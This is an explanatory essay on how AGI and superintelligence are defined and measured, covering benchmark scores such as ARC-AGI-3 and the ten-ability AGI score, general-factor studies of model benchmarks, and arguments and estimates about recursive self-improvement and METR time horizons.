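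By Chollet's definition, a program that reaches a given standard at an unfamiliar board game after 50 practice games is far more intelligent than one that needs five million, if both started with equally little built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his puzzle tests, explains that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, which hides how poorly the system copes with anything new. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

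Legg and Hutter's measure also gives fast learners higher scores, because slow ones miss rewards while they are learning. But it does not penalise built-in knowledge, so a program that already contained the answers would get full credit for them.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a model trained on a large share of everything people have written. If such a model handled a trade dispute well, researchers would have to work out how many similar disputes were in its training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* also inspired a dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), in which one speaker doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. A surgeon who took twice as long as others to train may still operate just as well. Similarly, a missile-defence program that developers trained at enormous expense would be no less of an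 obstacle to an attacker. Efficient learning would matter more if the attacker used a weapon the program had never encountered.

### The case that people are not general

Chollet describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2026) go further and argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Yann LeCun is a Turing Award winner who previously led AI research at Meta.

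Some argue that human intelligence is less general than it seems, because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive. Walking across a room feels easy and chess feels hard, yet computers mastered chess long before robots could walk reliably. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Bats find their way by echolocation, which few people can do. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive most of the problems they cannot solve.

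Goldfeder and colleagues classify definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do the tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks can be anything, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. Several well-known definitions fit into this grid, as does their own proposal.

| Definition | Learn or do | Scope |
|---|---|---|
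| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Do | Anything a computer could simulate |
| "Pretty much any cognitive task" people can do (Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind) | Do | Anything people can do, if it is cognitive |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most work of economic value |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learn | Anything people can do, and other useful tasks |

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as too broad to achieve, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Each opening pair can be followed by either 0 or 1, so any guess is right for one string and wrong for another. Every fixed rule therefore gets exactly four of the eight possible strings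 right, whether it repeats the second digit or always guesses 0. One rule can beat another only if some strings are more common than others.

Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives more weight to simple environments than to complex ones. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on limited resources. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This rules out mastering every task in advance, but not learning each one when it comes up, which is what they propose.

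Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as an alternative to AGI. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They do not specify what makes a task useful, although the scope of the definition depends on this. They also expect specialised systems to keep outperforming general ones, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. The robot results of autumn 2026, in which general models overtook several programs made for robots, are some evidence against this. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow for a large system that sends tasks to specialised parts of itself, so a successful general product would not necessarily prove them wrong.

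### The reply from Hassabis and Musk

The argument had become public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun told a podcast that general intelligence did not exist and that human generality was an illusion. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk said "Demis is right," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

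Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. He called the brain general because, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun's chess example missed the more impressive fact that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

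Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a strong reply to the point about Turing machines. A 1980s home computer could also run any program if it had enough time and memory, but it could not work out which program would solve a new problem.

The chess example is weaker, because it concerns performance rather than breadth. Carlsen can play chess, write a letter and learn to sail, and losing to a computer at chess does not narrow that range. People cannot search millions of chess positions or navigate like bats unaided, but they have extended their range by building chess computers and sonar. Some of this breadth belongs to societies rather than individuals, since nobody could design and build a 747 alone.

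The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training. People often do this, even if only for certain kinds of problems, so his own idea of intelligence seems to favour them too.

### Generality in our world

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that nobody can coherently call a system general without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources are available. Taken literally, "any problem" includes some that no computer can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If it instead means any problem from a more manageable set, whether a system counts as general depends on what is in that set.

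A system therefore cannot be general across all possible problems, but it can be general across the problems that occur in our world. These problems have much in common. The same physical laws and arithmetic apply in a shipyard and a hospital, and the people in both have broadly similar motives. Knowledge from one setting is often useful in another, which would not be true if every possible world were equally likely. The usual definition of AGI, a system that can handle or learn to handle roughly the full range of human problems, makes sense if "general" is limited to our world in this way. Hassabis could accept this definition, and Goldfeder and colleagues would object mainly to the word "general". Their Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would easily qualify as AGI under it.

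The problems that occur in our world also change, which can invalidate a claim of generality. Suppose a defence ministry will accept a system that fails at no more than 5 per cent of its tasks, and the system fails only when it is deliberately deceived, but does so every time. It would meet this standard if deception affected 2 per cent of tasks in peacetime, but would no longer meet it if that share rose to 10 per cent in a war. Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can have this effect, although the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the user tolerates. The change could easily be that large in a conflict, because an enemy that discovered the weakness would use deception as often as it could.

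## How general are the systems of 2026?

The leading AI systems of 2026 can discuss almost any subject, but they do some things far better than people and others far worse. Whether they count as general depends on how researchers measure breadth and how much weight they give to the weaknesses.

### Grading breadth

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme has several grades for performance but only two for breadth, narrow and general. A "competent AGI" must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Suppose one system does so on 55 of every 100 tasks in a government department, and another on 95. Both get the same grade, although the first leaves nearly half the department's work to people. A third system that does so on 45 is graded only "emerging AGI", although it trails the first by just 10 tasks and the first trails the second by 40.

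The scheme defines generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, so it is odd to treat generality as all or nothing. Testers could instead report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each grade.

OpenAI's charter measures a system's breadth by whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An advantage of this measure is that wages show how much each task counts. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold could also move as AI improves, because once machines do bookkeeping cheaply, for example, it makes up a smaller share of the economy and counts for less. Some of the work that matters most to the strategic balance,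 such as commanding a submarine, has no real market price.

### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they derive ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score", and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

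| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, composing one | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list in mind, following a film | 2 | 4 |
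| Long-term memory storage | Learning something new and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising images, spatial reasoning | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores form a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The numerical values a language model learns in training normally stay fixed afterwards, so the model keeps nothing from a conversation unless the surrounding software saves it. An employee with this problem could draft an excellent memo but would need to be told the same basic facts about the job every day.

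The systems' abilities are more uneven than the table suggests, because no ability can earn more than 10 points. A system that proves new theorems gets the same mark for mathematics as an educated adult who can do calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this cap because they wanted to measure human-level intelligence rather than expertise or economic effects. They also left out physical skills. But a state worried about a rival's AI would want to know about its superhuman abilities, which the AGI score doesn't measure.

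In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4, working as an agent with suitable software, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. The models of late 2026 also seem likely to score above GPT-5 but below 100 per cent, though nobody appears to have published a full test of them.

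### What an average hides

The AGI score is an average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that real minds and machines do not work like that, because a failure of memory also spoils the reasoning that depends on it. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

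Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities, out of 100, and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lowers the result further when scores are uneven. For a system with scores of 100 and 25, the three results are 62.5, 50 and 40.

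GPT-5's geometric mean is 0, because the ten scores are multiplied together and one of them is 0. Fourati's coherence measure, which averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent and GPT-4 about 7. The calculation used the first version of the ten-ability scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58. GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI by this measure and more than halfway by the ordinary average.

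The lower figure is not clearly better. Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If the replacement were a million times smaller, that mean would be about 4. The overall figure is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22 with a true zero.

A larger problem is that one bad score affects the measure strongly. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would average 90 per cent but score less than 40 for coherence, about the same as a system that was mediocre at everything. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its average would rise by only three points, to 60, but its coherence would more than double, to about 54.

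Both kinds of score also depend on how psychologists divide the mind into abilities. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 20 out of 100 for memory. Its average over nine abilities would be 61 per cent, and its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to GPT-5's 24 per cent than to its average. This is weak support for the 24 per cent figure, because the score on any test depends on how hard its makers made it.

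How much a missing ability matters depends on the job. Finding a software flaw may take an afternoon, and a system with no lasting memory can do it well, but running a ministry's relations with a difficult ally takes years of remembering who promised what. So for practical purposes, the ten separate scores are more useful than any single number made from them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

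ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle test that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows how far software can make up for a model's limited memory. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize also counts the actions a player needs, which fits Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning.

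In the first ARC-AGI-3 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

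| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

A game takes many separate requests to the model. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model loses its private reasoning between requests and keeps only the notes it wrote. The provider adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window.

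The table suggests that GPT-6 Astra struggled with the standard harness mainly because it could not keep its earlier reasoning. With the adapter, which preserved that reasoning, extra effort made almost no difference, and the model scored 96.7 per cent even with the effort set to "none". Without the adapter, more effort generally helped, perhaps because the model had to work things out again. The adapter also saved computing, as GPT-6 Astra used 49 per cent less text with it on the games that it solved with both harnesses.

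OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations turned on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Chollet accepts settings that are open to all of a company's customers and were not designed for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Critics could still object that such settings change the test, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* does about GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent.

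The lower score is better for comparing models, because all models are tested under the same conditions, and it also measures how well a model selects what to write down. The higher score is a better guide to what the product can do, because a government that bought the system would leave its memory switched on. However, remembering one game to its end is much easier than learning a job over several years, so a score of 99.9 per cent does not mean that GPT-6 Astra would get full marks for long-term memory.

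GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly by human standards. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. The comparison is with ordinary people rather than experts, because the players were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

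Newer models have done as well or better. ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, gives GPT-6.2 a score of 100 per cent in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72. The list doesn't name the harness for each score, but the models probably used provider adapters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3. Another version of Google's model, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 97.5 per cent with an adapter and 49.8 without one.

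Many other models still score near the bottom. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in October but only 5.81 on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap may come from the harness if its makers had no adapter. Even so, two models with similar scores on one test of general ability can have very different scores on another.

### The claims of September 2026

GPT-6 Astra's release set off the dispute about whether AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people might later trace the creation of AGI to this model. He stressed its ability to operate a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,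 had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that GPT-6 Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but this may be too strict a test of general intelligence. Most adults can't pick up a new language without an accent, as an eight-year-old can, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Such failures matter when they are common or spoil useful work.

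The scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra vary a great deal. AGI Society lists them:

| Test | Kind of task | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Practical work by agents | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working by typed commands | 57.9 |
| AutomationBench | Automating work tasks | 41.4 |

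A system that solves nearly every problem in a set meant to challenge professional mathematicians completes only 41 per cent of the tasks on AutomationBench, though most people would find the mathematics much harder. This is strong evidence of a jagged profile, but the size of the gap means little by itself because test makers choose how hard to make their tasks. A score of 41 per cent could be good if skilled office workers scored 50. Comparing the two abilities properly would require results from people on both tests.

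One likely reason for the pattern is that developers can easily check mathematical answers during training, whereas success in an open-ended job is harder to define. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, makes a related prediction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed by the model's ability to build a compact description of an unfamiliar game, but he expects it to have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be verified.

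ARC Prize was also careful, calling GPT-6 Astra a step change in ability but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the real world is more complicated and open-ended. The older puzzles give another reason for caution. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million adjustable values, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on a public version of ARC-AGI-2. That is more than the two GPT-5 scores that Fourati cites, though the sets of puzzles may differ. Such a small model could hardly do general office work, so a respectable score on a test of generality does not guarantee generality. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, which will require inventing new ideas.

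AGI Society compared the evidence with the many tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might pass for a person in written conversation. Some are practical, such as having a robot make coffee in a strange house, having it earn a university degree, or having a machine do the jobs that people are paid for. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten difficult tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society found that nobody had tried GPT-6 Astra on a number of the proposed measures, and for Turing's test it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

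It also warned against adding together the abilities of different systems. OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow in the same week, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked it. The distinction matters when judging whether one model is an AGI. It would matter less to a rival state, since OpenAI has both systems and can use them together.

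The obvious way to test Brockman's claim would be to apply OpenAI's own definition. OpenAI has a benchmark of paid professional work, GDPval, but published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The closest evidence is from computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fast progress, but a worker who failed at more than a quarter of the tasks would still need a lot of supervision.

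On this evidence, GPT-6 Astra is much too broad to count as narrow AI, but it probably does not cover enough of the range of human abilities to be an AGI in the usual sense. Even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, could not load the laundry into a washing machine in the robot simulation. Under Agüera y Arcas's looser definition, which requires only broad abilities, AGI arrived some time ago.

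### Whether one factor explains the scores

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on the rest, which seems to conflict with their jagged profiles. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. Psychologists summarise it with a single statistical factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences in people's scores on a set of mental tests. Several researchers have now repeated the analysis on AI models' benchmark scores.

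Studies have found that a single common factor accounts for most of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a figure of 75 per cent for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

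Part of this reflects progress. Models from 2025 are better than models from 2023 at nearly everything, so any two tests will seem related if a sample includes both years. When Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date, one factor still explained 77 per cent of the variation. Models released at about the same time therefore differ in something like overall ability, perhaps because some companies have more computing power, better data or better training methods. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, since the tests mostly measure knowledge a model has already acquired.

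Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities beneath the general factor. Once the factor was removed, competition mathematics clustered with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. Seven of the ten pairs of tests were now negatively correlated. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The general factor here is close to a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting a model's average from its scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The two clusters do not follow from the arithmetic in the same way, so they are better evidence, but 19 models are still very few.

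The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that, in four of the benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months and 64 per cent after that, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. This would be consistent with developers increasingly choosing what their models are good at. But the last figure comes from four models, and Krakauer says the data are too sparse to confirm a second factor.

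The general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it is consistent with each model having a jagged profile, in which it is much better at some tasks than others. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on mathematics and 2, 3 and 4 on memory. The ranking is the same on both tests, and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet all three models are good at mathematics and very bad at memory. If all three had scored zero on memory, that test would have dropped out of the analysis, because scores that don't vary can't be correlated with scores on other tests.

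The choice of benchmarks also matters, because the ones in these studies mostly consist of written questions or small programming tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong common factor partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. The results therefore don't justify expecting the same factor to extend to tasks such as loading a dishwasher or remembering last month's meeting.

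A government trying to judge a rival's AI can draw different inferences from the two findings. If the rival's new model is much better than its last one at mathematics, it is probably also better at programming and science, even if nobody outside has tested it on those. But the government could not conclude from the mathematics that the model can run a supply depot, because even the best models may be weak at that kind of work. To find out, someone would have to test a comparable model on it.

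## Superintelligence and the argument that general AI leads to it

A superintelligence would have the breadth of an AGI and, in nearly every field, the performance of a superhuman narrow system. Nobody has built one. The main reason to expect one soon is an old argument that AI systems able to do AI research would make better AI systems, which would be even better at that research.

### Bostrom's three forms

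Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms such a system could take. One is a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could do nine years of thinking about a negotiation while the other side's diplomats slept for eight hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains this by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not work out how the planets move, and some problems may be beyond people in the same way.

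Each form suits different work. Checking 10,000 computer programs for flaws is easy to divide, so a collective would do it well. A long proof in which every step depends on the one before is hard to divide, so speed would help more. Bostrom thought that any one of the three could eventually build the other two, so which came first might not matter in the long run, though it could matter a great deal in a two-week crisis.

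### Famous theorems and office work

AI solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. In November, mathematicians used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, OpenAI released a method devised by AI for linear programming, the mathematics of allocating limited resources. The number of steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof-checking program Lean confirmed the main result.

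AI did better on these problems than generations of excellent mathematicians. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on office tasks than on mathematics. The podcaster Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward, but "can't be my video editor".

Such a model is not a superintelligence, because brilliance in one field cannot make up for weakness in the rest. GPT-6 is better described as a general system with extremely uneven abilities than as a narrow intelligence, as Patel calls it. A system that was superhuman at mathematics, programming and finding flaws in software could still upset the strategic balance long before it could run an office. If it were also strong at AI research, it might help to build a system that could do the rest.

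### Thousands of human-level agents

A second hard case is a large group of ordinary agents. If a government ran 5,000 copies of a system that was as good as a competent civil servant at everything, each copy would be an AGI. Google DeepMind's definition requires a superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of people. The 5,000 copies would only equal a ministry of the same size, so together they would not qualify.

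Five thousand copies of one AI model could each work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an office worker. If they also worked five times as fast, they could do as much as roughly 100,000 people. But 5,000 workers can form about 12.5 million pairs, so somebody has to decide who talks to whom and which plan to follow when plans conflict. The copies also tend to share the model's blind spots, which makes them poor at checking one another's work. If one misreads a clause in a treaty, the others may well misread it too.

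Whether the group counts as a collective superintelligence therefore depends on its speed, its numbers and, above all, its organisation. Testers could not find this out by examining one agent, so a law that defines superintelligence by what a single model can do could miss a collective one.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

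The argument rests on four premises:

1. Machines can match people at designing intelligent machines.
2. Better designers make still better machines, which are better designers in turn.
3. The returns do not fall too fast. Improvements may become harder to find, but not so quickly that the difficulty outweighs the designers' growing ability.
4. Nothing else limits the pace, such as a shortage of computers.

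Good started with a machine that was already better than everyone at everything, but the first premise requires only a machine that is good at AI research. It could be bad at other things, such as diplomacy. AI research is one of the things people can do, so an AGI would satisfy the premise, at least if it matched professional AI researchers.

If the argument starts from a weaker machine, it needs an extra step at the end. The four premises lead only to machines that are extraordinarily good at designing machines. Reaching superintelligence also requires those machines to be able to make systems that are good at medicine, negotiation and war. Much of the disagreement in late 2026 is about this extra step.

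### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows what "too fast" means in the third premise. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the total amount of research that has gone into it:

*A* = *R*^*r*

The number *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research doubles the level of the software. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, so research effort is proportional to *A*.

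To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last, but the AI is now twice as good and does the research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long.

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research needed, compared with the last doubling | 1.59 times | 2 times | 2.69 times |
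| Time needed, compared with the last doubling | 0.79 times | The same | 1.35 times |
| First doubling, for example | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | About 3 weeks | 6 months | About 7 years |
| All ten doublings | 26 months | 5 years | 27 years |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1; if *r* is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, would take two years if *r* is 1.5 and a generation if it is 0.7.

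With *r* at 1.5, the model also predicts an infinite number of doublings within 29 months. That cannot happen because there must be a limit to how well a program can run on a given computer, so the model can describe the start of an explosion but not where it would stop.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how much software has improved with how much research went into it. If total research doubled while software became four times as efficient, *r* would be 2. Much of this work comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A software intelligence explosion is one that comes from better programs alone, running on existing computers.

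Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* extends the simple model with a sudden speed-up when AI takes over the research and a limit on how good software can get. Forethought considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. It estimated about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years of progress would happen in that time.

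At 0.4 each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 60 per cent as long, so this range includes both rapid slowdown and rapid acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports the same problem for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, where estimates fall on both sides of 1 and the measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That criticism seems fair of the percentages, but the model is still useful for showing that the outcome depends heavily on a number nobody has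 measured well.

### METR's time horizons

The first premise is easier to test, because researchers can give AI systems parts of an AI researcher's job. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures what it calls a time horizon. It has skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model with a horizon of 27 hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes these people 27 hours, though it may finish much sooner.

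The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month in about ten months and a working year in just under two years.

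The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

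Each doubling of task length also may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models are already past the 30-minute mark, so the small rise in difficulty below it cannot explain their latest gains.

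A more serious doubt is whether AI research resembles METR's tasks. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both jobs require judgement about what is worth doing or believing, and so does choosing the next research project.

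### AI research inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by the company's account, agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

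The agents are much better at some tasks than others. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI found in November that they completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

If agents succeed at slightly under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The gap is wider when agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time. At that success rate, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

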